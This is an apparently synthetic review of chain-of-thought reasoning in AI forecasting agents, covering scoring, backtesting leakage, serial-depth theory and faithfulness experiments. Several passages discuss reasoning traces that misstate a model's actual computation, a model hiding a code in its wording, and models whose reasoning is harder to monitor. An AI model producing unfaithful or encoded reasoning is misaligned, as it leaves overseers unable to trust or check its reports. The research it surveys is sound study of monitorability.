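# Chain-of-thought reasoning in forecasting agents: its effect on accuracy and its faithfulness to the model's computation

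## Forecasting agents, written reasoning and how both are measured

A forecasting agent is an AI system that estimates the probability of a future event. It combines a large language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue text, with tools, usually a web search. The events are ones that people bet on or plan around, such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates in September. Forecasters call this judgmental forecasting, to distinguish it from statistical forecasting, which applies a mathematical model to tables of data. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the price of a building. Comparable sales and market trends yield a statistical estimate, but a news report that the foundation next door is shifting calls for judgment.

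Forecasting agents usually write out their reasoning before they answer. The model lists evidence, recalls how often similar things have happened, sets out the case for each outcome, and then gives a number. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or reasoning trace. They study how much it improves the forecast and whether it reflects what actually produced the forecast, a property called faithfulness.

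### One question from start to finish

In January 2025 President Trump ordered the US government to rename the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. A few months later the forecasting platform Metaculus asked AI systems, "Will WorldAtlas.com display the Gulf of America before July 1, 2025?" In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) ran an agent on this question five times and printed the record of one run.

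The agent started with an estimate of 0.50 because it had no information. After a first search, it noted that attempts at renaming usually fail, with a base rate below 1%, and lowered its estimate to 0.05. It then found the executive order and the news that Google Maps had changed its label, and raised the estimate to 0.65. The estimate stayed there for several steps while more searches found nothing decisive. A late search showed that WorldAtlas's maps are fixed images that someone has to edit by hand. At the tenth step the agent submitted 0.28, commenting that static sites take one to three years to update. WorldAtlas did not make the change in time.

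Alternating between thinking and searching follows a design called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, which Yao, Zhao and colleagues introduced in *ReAct* (2022). The model writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, reads the result (the "observation"), and starts again. ReAct treats a thought as another action, but one that changes only the context, meaning the text that the model reads before its next step. If the context at step *t* is *c*, a thought *a* changes it to (*c*, *a*), whereas a search also adds an observation. Murphy's agent could repeat this loop up to ten times, choosing at each step between searching the web, summarising the pages it had found, opening a particular address, querying a database and submitting a forecast.

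A forecast from a single run is unreliable. All five WorldAtlas runs started at 0.50, but different search queries led to different pages, and the final estimates had a standard deviation of 0.20. Alur and colleagues found the same instability and attribute it to missed information, anchoring on a wrong base rate and randomness in the model's output. The usual remedy is to average the forecasts from several runs. When the score is a squared error, the mean forecast is guaranteed to score at least as well as the runs do on average. It can still score worse than the best run, as it did here, where the mean was 0.57 because only one of the five runs identified the static maps.

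Some systems use another model instead of an average to combine individual forecasts. Alur and colleagues first had a model read all the forecasts and choose a final one, but this was substantially less accurate than the plain mean because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They had more success with a supervisor model that reads the reasoning traces, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to resolve them. Murphy tried a version of this supervisor and found it worse than the mean in preliminary tests, so it is unclear whether supervisors help. Such a system is an agent pipeline, in which one stage passes text to the next. A trace that the supervisor reads can therefore affect the final forecast even if it had no effect on the forecast of the model that wrote it.

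The last step is a statistical correction. Language models give probabilities too close to 0.5. Alur and colleagues describe models giving 0.6 to events that should get about 0.85. The common fix is Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds of the forecast, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by one constant and adds another. The system's builders fit both constants to earlier forecasts with known outcomes. If the multiplier is 2 and the added constant is 0, a forecast of 0.6 becomes 0.69 and one of 0.9 becomes 0.99. The gain depends on the model, and Murphy could detect none overall with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. After averaging and scaling, the forecast the user sees may not appear in any of the traces.

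### Scoring a forecast

The standard measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. On the WorldAtlas question, the lone sceptical run scored 0.08 and the five-run mean scored 0.32.

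The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards honest forecasts. If an event's true probability is *q*, a forecast of *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The second term comes from the randomness of the outcome, and reasoning can't reduce it. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, even a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21. Differences in skill therefore tend to be small relative to the score itself, and detecting them takes many questions.

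Squared probabilities mean little to most readers, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed the Brier Index in 2026:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

The index is calculated by averaging the Brier score over all questions and then taking the square root. Perfect forecasts get an index of 100, and a constant forecast of 0.5 gets 50. A forecaster who gives 0.7 to each of two events, only one of which happens, has a mean Brier score of 0.29 and an index of about 46, slightly worse than forecasting 0.5 for both. Around an index of 70, near what the best forecasters score, one point corresponds to a difference of roughly 0.006 in Brier score.

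Forecasters are also judged on calibration. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Expected calibration error measures how far forecasts are from this ideal. The analyst sorts forecasts into bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of forecasts in it. Murphy's agent had an error of 0.083 on a sample of 80 questions. A forecaster can have a low calibration error and still be nearly useless. If 40% of the events in a test happen, a forecaster who answers 0.4 every time has no calibration error but a Brier score of 0.24.

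### Backtesting and leaked information

Real forecasts take weeks or years to resolve. Researchers who want results sooner use backtesting. They pick questions whose outcomes they already know, restrict the agent to information from before a cutoff date, and score its forecasts immediately. The method fails if later information reaches the agent, which happens easily.

The choice of questions can give away answers, as Daniel Paleka and colleagues explain in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). Suppose a researcher in 2026 collects questions from 2024 and keeps those that have resolved. If "Will X happen before 2030?" is among them, it is nearly always because X has happened. Search engines also leak information about later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to dates before 2020, and the results included an article on the mechanics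 of the Electoral College. Such an article may contain no later information, but it ranks highly for that query only because of what happened at the US Capitol in 2021.

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) found that Google's date filter let through at least one page with important later information for 71% of 393 resolved questions, and a page that directly revealed the answer for 41%. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81% and 55%. Some pages carried an old date but had been updated since, and others had links to recent stories in the margin. The forecasting model's Brier score was 0.24 with clean documents, barely better than always predicting 50%, and 0.10 with strongly leaking ones, a score that would look like an expert's.

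Careful backtests can reduce leakage of later information. Murphy combined a date filter on searches, a second model that discarded results containing such information, date limits on data tools, and a block on sites that might show the outcome. Another model audited the search results that the agent saw and flagged only 1.5% of them. However, the flagged results came up in 14 of the 76 questions on which the agent had searched the web, and no human checked the auditing model's verdicts.

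Leakage can also come from what the model learned in training. Murphy chose models whose stated training cutoff fell before the benchmark's forecast dates and scanned their traces for facts from after those dates, but notes that a trace without such facts does not rule out leakage. A model could have learned the outcome in training and still write an argument from base rates. Leakage can also distort a comparison between forecasts with and without reasoning, because a model that can look up or recall the answer has little need to reason. The cleanest remedy is to ask only about events that have not happened yet, as in ForecastBench, an ongoing test that Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) built for both AI systems and people.

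### How agents compare with expert forecasters

By late 2026 the best agents are about level with expert humans, though the result varies by contest. In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a long record of exceptional accuracy. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, although teams do better. The institute also lists the age of the human data as a caveat. In a Metaculus contest that used fresh human forecasts, a team of ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935; Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026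 Results*). The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Individual professionals still took the top four places. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans, but withdrew that judgment in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

### What counts as reasoning

Experiments on "reasoning" differ in which text they remove. The oldest kind is text that the prompt asks for, either with a phrase like "think step by step" or, for a forecast, by asking the model to describe the status quo and one path to each outcome before giving a probability. Experimenters remove it by changing the prompt. More recently, developers have trained models to think at length before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it. This thinking sits in a separate block, which some companies hide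 or show only in summary. Asking for just a number does not remove it, so experimenters have to switch the thinking off or make the model answer with the block empty.

A rationale is an explanation for the reader that comes with the answer. Karger and colleagues collected rationales from human forecasters along with their probabilities, and many AI systems supply them too. A model's rationale may differ a lot from the trace that came before it.

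Agents add two more kinds of written reasoning. The first is a scratchpad tool, which lets the model write notes during a task. Calling it retrieves no information, so it is in effect a ReAct thought written as a tool call. The second is a running summary of beliefs, which the model in Murphy's agent rewrites at every step. The summary contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence on each side, the open questions and an explanation of why the estimate changed. Murphy also tested the agent without this summary in an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures what changes. The model still reasoned before each action, so the result measures the value of the summary, not of reasoning in general.

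### Helping and reporting are different things

A trace's effect on accuracy is separate from whether it shows how the model arrived at its forecast. On many ForecastBench questions, the prompt includes the current price from a prediction market, which is already a strong forecast. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that by August 2026 none of the 527 entrants had beaten the price they were given, after allowing for the number of comparisons. According to Good Judgment, forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. If a model sees a price of 0.62, writes that it will follow the market, and answers 0.62, its trace accurately describes how it reached the forecast, but deleting the trace would not make the forecast less accurate.

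Conversely, a trace can improve the forecast by recording what the agent has already searched and helping it choose the next query, yet omit something else that raised or lowered the number. Hedging may be a real example. Alur and colleagues found models answering 0.95 on questions whose outcome was certain, explaining that "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe." They suspect that this hedging comes from training on human feedback, which the explanation does not mention.

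A trace can be faithful to the model's computation even when what it states is false. Yao and colleagues read 50 correct answers from each of two methods on a set of trivia-like questions. With chain of thought alone, 14% of the correct answers rested on invented facts or reasoning, compared with 6% for ReAct, which could consult Wikipedia. An invented fact may have led the model to its answer, and in that case the trace correctly reports the cause of the answer even though the fact is false.

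In the WorldAtlas run, the model's estimate fell from 0.65 to 0.28 at the final step, with no new search result to account for the drop. Murphy attributes the drop to the model finally combining two earlier doubts about static maps. That is consistent with the record, but the estimate could also have fallen for some other reason and the model could have written the remark about static sites to match, since it generated the forecast and the comment together. Reading the text can't settle which explanation is right; someone would have to change the text, or prevent the model from writing it, and see whether the estimate changed.

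## Why writing out reasoning can change an answer, and what would make it faithful

Written reasoning can change a forecast because the text a model has already written becomes input for what it writes next. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nearly all of them are transformers, networks that turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass it through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer uses a mechanism called attention to bring in information from earlier tokens, then processes the result. After the last layer, the model picks the next token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process.

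A model uses the same number of layers for an easy question as for a hard one. A longer prompt gives each layer more to process at once, but it adds hardly any steps that must happen one after another. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated upper limits on these sequential steps for Google's Gemma 3 models, counting an addition or multiplication of two numbers as one step. For the largest model, the limit is 11,662 steps per token at the longest text length it accepts. Doubling the text length raises the limit by only 20 steps.

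A model has to write text to do more sequential computation than its layers allow in one pass. When it processes a new token, each layer can use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but the top layers' results reach the bottom layers only through the token the model chose. The text therefore serves as working memory. Once an agent has written "base rate below 1%", even the lowest layers can use that figure.

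Padding does not have the same effect as written reasoning. A row of dots at most gives the model more room for parallel work, as nostalgebraist points out in the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. Dots carry no information, so they can't pass an intermediate result to the next step.

### What a transformer can compute with and without written steps

Suppose a ball is under the first of five cups. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 4, and finally 1 and 2. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap produces 3, 3, 4, 1, 2. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next swap, so the steps don't get harder as the list grows. A model that has to answer immediately must work through all the swaps in one pass through its layers.

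Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the range of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of steps it writes. They compared transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from its input to its output. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of some fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Tracking the cups lies outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, which complexity theorists widely believe but nobody has proved. In that case, a transformer that answers immediately will fail once there are enough swaps.

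| Written steps, for an input of length *n* | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most, problems that need memory proportional to log *n* |
| Proportional to *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can do, including tracking the cups |
| A power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

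The last two rows assume an idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its numbers between layers.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved similar results for arithmetic with brackets and for systems of linear equations in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*. Under the same assumption about TC⁰, no transformer of fixed depth and practical width can directly evaluate every expression once the expressions are long enough. A transformer that writes out the working one operation at a time can do so at any length with five layers. The difficulty comes from how poorly the work splits into parallel parts, not from the amount of work. Feng and colleagues also trained models on these tasks and two others. Models that answered directly mostly scored below 60%, while those trained on worked solutions learned the tasks and could also handle longer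 problems. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves more generally that, with *T* written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit of size *T* can.

These theorems provide only limited evidence about real models. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the theory fixes the number of layers and lets the input grow without limit, whereas real models have a maximum input length. A model could also solve the cup problem in fewer steps by merging neighbouring swaps in parallel, since two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement. A thousand swaps would then take ten rounds of merging, which might fit into a few dozen layers. The theorems also concern what a network could compute with the right internal settings, which training may never find.

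### What this implies for forecasting

Weighing evidence may need few sequential steps. An event with a base rate of 20% has odds of 1 to 4. If one report triples the odds, a second doubles them and a third halves them, the odds become 3 to 4, a probability of about 43%. Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, many of which can be done in parallel, so 32 numbers can be summed in five rounds of adding pairs. Feng and colleagues show that a single attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in a layer, can average the values at a chosen set of earlier positions. So a model could in principle read thirty news items and combine them before it writes anything. Judging the strength of each item may be harder than combining them, but the model can judge all the items at once.

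In base-rate arithmetic, more of the steps depend on earlier results. Suppose a type of event has happened six times in 15 years, and a forecaster has to estimate the chance that it will happen in the next ten weeks. The rate is 0.4 a year, so the expected number in ten weeks is about 0.077, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.077), or about 7%. If three weeks then pass without an event, the forecaster has to redo the last two steps for the remaining seven weeks and gets about 5%. A large model may manage a calculation this short in one pass. A ranked-choice election is harder, because each round's elimination determines which votes move in the next round.

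If written reasoning helped only by adding serial depth, removing it would do little harm to forecasts that rest on weighing reports and more harm to those that rest on long calculations. But listing precedents may help a model recall one it would otherwise have missed, which the theorems don't cover. An agent's search queries and results also stay in its context, so it can carry information from one step to the next even if it writes no thoughts.

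### Two routes from the prompt to the forecast

Although text can carry a computation, a particular trace may not have done so. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) treats this as a causal question. Information from the prompt can reach the answer through the reasoning, which is the mediated path, or straight from the prompt, which is the direct path. In an ordinary transformer, the direct path is always open because the model can still attend to the prompt when it writes the answer.

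An experimenter can estimate how much of the effect of new information passes through the written reasoning and how much bypasses it. Suppose an agent gives a 30% chance of an interest-rate cut in September. When the experimenter adds a weak jobs report to the prompt, the agent writes new reasoning and raises its forecast to 60%. The experimenter then combines the new prompt with the old reasoning, which the agent wrote without the report, and asks only for the number. If the agent now answers 50%, then 20 points of the rise bypassed the reasoning and the other 10 came through it.

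There is a fourth combination, the old prompt with the new reasoning. Suppose it gives 45%.

| | Old reasoning | New reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt** | 30% | 45% |
| **New prompt** (with jobs report) | 50% | 60% |

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measure both effects from the top left cell. Writing *p* for the forecast probability:

Direct effect = *p*(new prompt, old reasoning) − *p*(old prompt, old reasoning) = 50 − 30 = 20 points

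Indirect effect = *p*(old prompt, new reasoning) − *p*(old prompt, old reasoning) = 45 − 30 = 15 points

These add up to 35 points, although the forecast rose by only 30, because the two routes overlap. The new reasoning repeats the news about jobs, so it changes the forecast more when the prompt lacks the report. It contributes 10 points with the new prompt and 15 with the old one. Both figures are correct, but a study has to state which it uses.

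Such estimates need many runs, because forecasts on the same question vary so much that a 10-point gap between two runs could easily be chance. The mixed cells are also artificial, because a model with a jobs report in its prompt would rarely write reasoning that ignores it. Its forecast in these cells may partly reflect how it handles the mismatch.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues set three requirements for a faithful trace. They write *P* for the prompt, *C* for the chain of thought and *A* for the answer.

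A trace is sufficient if it lets a reader predict the answer. Formally, this means that *H*(*A* | *C*), the uncertainty that remains about the answer once the trace is known, is low. This is a weak requirement for forecasts, since any trace that ends by stating the forecast, such as "so about 60%", meets it.

A trace is complete if the prompt gives almost no information about the answer beyond what is in the trace, or *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) ≈ 0. The trace in the interest-rate example is incomplete, because the jobs report moved the forecast by 20 points while the reasoning stayed the same.

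A trace is necessary if changing it changes the answer, which only an experiment can show.

A trace can meet one requirement and fail another. A reader might be able to predict the forecast perfectly from a trace that had no effect on it, because the model copied the number from a market price in the prompt. Another trace might strongly affect the forecast but omit a market price that also affected it.

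In this literature, "necessary" can also mean that the model can't do the task without writing out its reasoning. A trace can be necessary in the earlier sense but not in this one, because a model may rely on its trace for a question it could have answered immediately.

### Incomplete, false and after the fact

A trace that had little effect on the forecast may still be an accurate account of how the model reached it. Nostalgebraist gives the example of a question so easy that the model works out the answer in one pass, then writes both the reasoning and the answer from what it already has. Editing the reasoning would not change the answer, but the reasoning could still be a correct record. A model could also hide a code in its wording, so that the answer depended on the text for reasons no reader could see. A causal test, such as editing the reasoning, therefore provides evidence about whether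 a trace is accurate but can't settle the question alone.

Zaman and Srivastava distinguish traces that omit part of the computation from traces that misrepresent it. A transformer computes with many numbers in parallel, so any summary in sentences has to omit most of the computation. If a forecast rests on a jobs report and a market price, a trace that mentions only the jobs report is incomplete, while one that claims the model ignored the market price is false. An incomplete trace can still help a reader who wants to know what might change the forecast, but a false one misleads that reader. Researchers disagree about whether a trace that omits a hint planted in the prompt is incomplete or false.

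After-the-fact reasoning is easy to recognise when the model writes it after the forecast, because a transformer attends only to earlier tokens and so the explanation can't have influenced the forecast. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly distinguishes systems that use a chain of thought to reason from systems that don't, in which any such text plays no role in the computation.

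Reasoning that comes before the number is harder to classify, because the model's answer may already be determined before the first word. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested individual steps in mathematical reasoning by having a model finish the solution many times from each point. In one geometry problem, the model checked for errors in two similar-looking lines. One had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the other raised it from about 52% to 94%. On easier problem sets, fewer solutions contained any step that made a real difference.

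### Is reasoning reliable when the task needs it?

Barez, Wu and colleagues argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025) that readers should not treat a chain of thought as an explanation without further checks. They set three conditions for faithfulness: the reasoning must be sound; the answer must depend on it, so that replacing a statement with its opposite would change the answer; and it must include all the relevant causes. The first condition makes their standard stricter than a purely causal one, because a chain of thought that accurately shows the mistake behind a forecast would still fail.

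Barez and colleagues give two examples from simple mathematics. In one, a model calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment, so the correction must have happened outside the text. In the other, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by a kind of lookup for numbers of roughly that size, but when asked about its method, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. They also estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it as a way to interpret the model. They want researchers to check reasoning traces by intervening on the model's internal activity.

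The opposing view is that a trace becomes reliable when the model can't do the task without it. Du and colleagues attribute this view to Emmons and colleagues (2025) and to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The main evidence is METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). METR gave three models mathematics problems that they consistently failed, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others took work to decipher. METR counted a clue as needing reasoning if the model could decipher it without writing anything in 1% of attempts or fewer.

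METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that needed reasoning. It found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor acknowledged the clue, and METR thinks these may be labelling errors. A second AI model, which saw the problem and the reasoning but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that did not.

This depends on a lenient standard that METR calls relaxed faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The trace passes because it shows the calculation, even though the dream is made up. Under a strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. METR also used an unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues.

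Much of the conflict comes from differences between the tasks. A model can add 36 and 59 in a single pass, so METR's argument gives no reason to expect the explanation to match the computation. Barez and colleagues are right that a reader can't tell from a trace's appearance which situation it came from. METR's evidence is strong for puzzles with definite intermediate steps that a reader can look for, but it gives less assurance that a trace includes every influence on a judgment.

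The argument from need also assumes that writing text is the model's only way to extend its serial computation, and new designs could change that. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that feeds the top layer's full list of numbers back to the bottom layer along with the chosen token, and often writes shorter reasoning as a result. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reports that looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly before writing, can match the deterministic computations of written reasoning using as many repetitions as the reasoning has steps.

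Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that the unwritten serial depth of models with public weights has grown only slowly in recent years. They are less sure that this holds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of the company's earlier models. The cause is unclear, and OpenAI's chief scientist has put the model's depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Even in an ordinary transformer, the fact that a task needs written reasoning guarantees only that information passes through the text. We expect people to be able to read that text because the model was trained on human writing, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that much heavier training for correct answers could make that less likely.

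A forecasting trace can contain both steps that depend on written text and steps that don't. In the WorldAtlas run, the model read the fact about static maps as text, but it may not have needed to write anything to lower its estimate at the end, and METR's result offers little assurance about that last step.

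## Experiments that compare forecasts with and without reasoning

Researchers measure how written reasoning affects forecasts by having a model answer the same questions with and without reasoning, then comparing the scores. The gains have mostly been small, and they depend on what the questions ask for.

### Reasoning that the prompt asks for

The earlier experiments used models without a separate thinking block. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four such models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model answered 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench that resolved in December 2024, after its training data ended. The control prompt asked for a probability in a set format. The chain-of-thought prompt added a one-sentence instruction to work step by step and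 explain the reasoning at each stage.

Chain of thought improved the Brier score by 0.011 on average, or about 5%, since the four models' mean scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227. The study compared 37 prompts with a control, so a few would look better by luck. After a correction for this, the difference was not statistically significant (adjusted p = 0.774). That p-value looks too high, because the estimate was 2.04 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.04 before correction and 0.25 after it. The published value seems to have been corrected twice. The difference isn't significant at 0.25 either, but the data are compatible with anything from almost no benefit to an improvement of about 0.02, roughly the gap between the best and worst of the four models.

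The comparison may also understate how much reasoning helps, because some control answers may have included reasoning. The control prompt did not forbid an explanation, and models could write up to 2,000 tokens under every prompt.

Two prompts clearly made forecasts less accurate. One asked for Bayesian reasoning, in which a forecaster starts from a prior probability and adjusts it for each piece of evidence. It worsened the Brier score by 0.030. The other, called "Propose-Evaluate-Select", worsened it by 0.033. Both also moved forecasts further from 50%. The average distance was 13.4 percentage points under the control prompt, 17.2 points under chain of thought and 19.9 points under Bayesian reasoning. Moving every forecast from 13 to 20 points away from 50% would improve the average Brier score only if more than about two-thirds of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

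Schoenegger and colleagues then ran a second study with longer prompts, some from other researchers and AI companies, and added OpenAI's early reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. No prompt reliably improved accuracy.

Karger and colleagues limited reasoning more strictly in the first round of ForecastBench. In one condition, a model could write at most 50 tokens, enough for little more than a number. In the other, it could write up to 1,300 tokens in a "scratchpad", following a procedure set out in the prompt. The table shows Brier scores (lower is better) without and then with the scratchpad, for models that received no news articles or market prices. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Data questions ask how a published series, such as a share price or a temperature, will change.

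| Model | Overall | Data questions | Market questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.163 → 0.144 | 0.192 → 0.169 | 0.134 → 0.120 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.160 → 0.143 | 0.204 → 0.172 | 0.117 → 0.115 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.157 → 0.145 | 0.217 → 0.162 | 0.097 → 0.128 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.161 → 0.171 | 0.186 → 0.201 | 0.136 → 0.141 |

Three models improved by 0.012 to 0.019, and the fourth got worse. Improvements of this size are consistent with Schoenegger and colleagues' data. Most of the improvement came from data questions. On market questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro did much worse with the scratchpad.

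Half the questions in this test ask about pairs of events, such as the chance that both happen or that only the first does, so the model has to combine two probabilities. Written steps should help with that calculation. Karger and colleagues also scored the models on 200 single questions, where the scratchpad helped less. Its advantage on data questions shrank from 0.023 to 0.007 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0.055 to 0.023 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and GPT-4 Turbo did worse with it by 0.014. This fits the idea that reasoning helps most when a forecast requires arithmetic, but the evidence is weak. Scores on the smaller set are noisier, and Claude 3 Opus was an exception, scoring better overall with the scratchpad on single questions (0.155 against 0.165 without it).

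The scratchpad prompt also gave the model more than space to reason. Its instructions came from an earlier forecasting system, whose builders had revised them while tracking the Brier score and had added advice to prevent common mistakes. Some of the gain may come from that advice.

### Answering with an empty thinking block

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, emptied the thinking block of Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a reasoning model that the company Eternis built for forecasting. Eternis made the smaller Eternis-Forecaster 8B by training the general-purpose model Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions with known answers and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. The researchers work at Eternis and at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Goodfire's AI research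 agent ran the experiments, and the human authors gave feedback and reviewed the work.

The questions came from OpenForesight, a dataset generated from news articles and introduced in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025). Each question has one correct answer of up to three words, which can't be a number. For example, one asks where Rangers and Club Brugge will play the second leg of their 2025 Champions League play-off. The model has to name the stadium and state the probability that its answer is right. It can't search, but its prompt usually includes passages from five news articles. A second AI model checks whether the answer matches the correct one, so that "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" count as the same.

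The Eternis models write their reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, then write the answer. To force an answer without reasoning, Sarfati and colleagues ended the prompt with an empty pair of these markers, followed by the marker that begins the answer, so the model had to answer immediately. They collected ten forced and ten reasoned runs for each question in a 302-question test set and in two question sets from Al Jazeera, which differ from the training questions in theme and format.

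Reasoning raised accuracy on the test set by 1.9 percentage points, equivalent to about six questions out of 302. The gain was smaller on the Al Jazeera questions. Forced and reasoned runs also resembled each other in other ways:

| | Test set | Al Jazeera, late 2025 | Al Jazeera, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer is the same as the most common reasoned answer | 67% | 64% | 56% |
| Rank correlation between forced and reasoned confidence | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

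A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the questions by the model's confidence gave the same order in both conditions. The overall level of confidence was also nearly the same.

Reasoning seldom corrected a wrong answer. When the forced answer was wrong, the model switched to the correct one after reasoning on only 4% of questions. It kept the same wrong answer on 72% and switched to a different wrong answer on the rest, about a quarter. Sarfati and colleagues also measured the probability that the model assigned to each possible answer just before writing one. Reasoning made the leading candidate more probable on two-thirds of the questions. They conclude that reasoning mostly strengthens the model's commitment to an answer it already favoured and seldom leads to a better one.

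### Are forecasts fixed before the reasoning starts?

Sarfati and colleagues write that forecasts are "largely fixed before reasoning begins". The 67% match is hard to interpret without knowing how often reasoned runs agree with each other. If a model gives answer A in 50% of its reasoned runs, B in 30% and C in 20%, a single reasoned run matches the most common answer half the time, and two reasoned runs match each other only 38% of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38).

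The best available comparison comes from the smaller model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B. Sarfati and colleagues ran it ten times on each of 296 questions at ten temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words). At the lowest temperature, 66% of runs gave the most common answer for their question, and the share fell steadily to 30% at the highest. It was therefore probably around half at the middling temperature the researchers used for their other experiments. If the 32B model is similar, its forced answer matches the usual reasoned answer at least as often as a single reasoned run does.

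This supports using the forced answer as a low-compute substitute for a reasoned one, but it doesn't show that the forecast is fixed, because reasoned runs on the same prompt often end in different answers. The prompt seems to set the odds of each possible answer, with each run drawing one according to those odds.

The comparison is also rough, because the two models differ in size and the most common answer in ten forced runs would be more stable than the answer from any one run. A proper test would measure how often the most common answers agree between two separate batches of ten reasoned runs from the 32B model. If they agreed on 70% of questions, skipping the reasoning would change the answer hardly more often than rerunning the reasoning would. If they agreed on 95%, reasoning would be changing the answer on more than a quarter of the questions, even if accuracy barely changed.

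Even a perfect match between forecasts with and without reasoning would not prove that the model didn't use its reasoning, since a model can use reasoning it doesn't need. Sarfati and colleagues have separate evidence that much of the outcome is determined before the reasoning starts. Probes reading the 8B model's internal activations at the end of the prompt could predict fairly well whether its answer would be right.

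### Is an empty thinking block a fair test?

An empty reasoning block may put the model at a disadvantage, because the prompt still tells it to think step by step and Eternis presumably gave it little practice at answering without doing so. The format may not be completely unfamiliar, since Qwen3-8B can run with its thinking switched off. Any disadvantage would make the forced answers less accurate and reasoning look more valuable than it is, so it can't explain why the gain was so small. A model trained to answer immediately might close the 1.9-point gap altogether.

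Reasoning could still have mattered during training. A model trained by reasoning through thousands of questions may learn which kinds of answer tend to be right, and later give those answers without reasoning first. The forced-answer experiment measures only what reasoning adds when the model makes a forecast.

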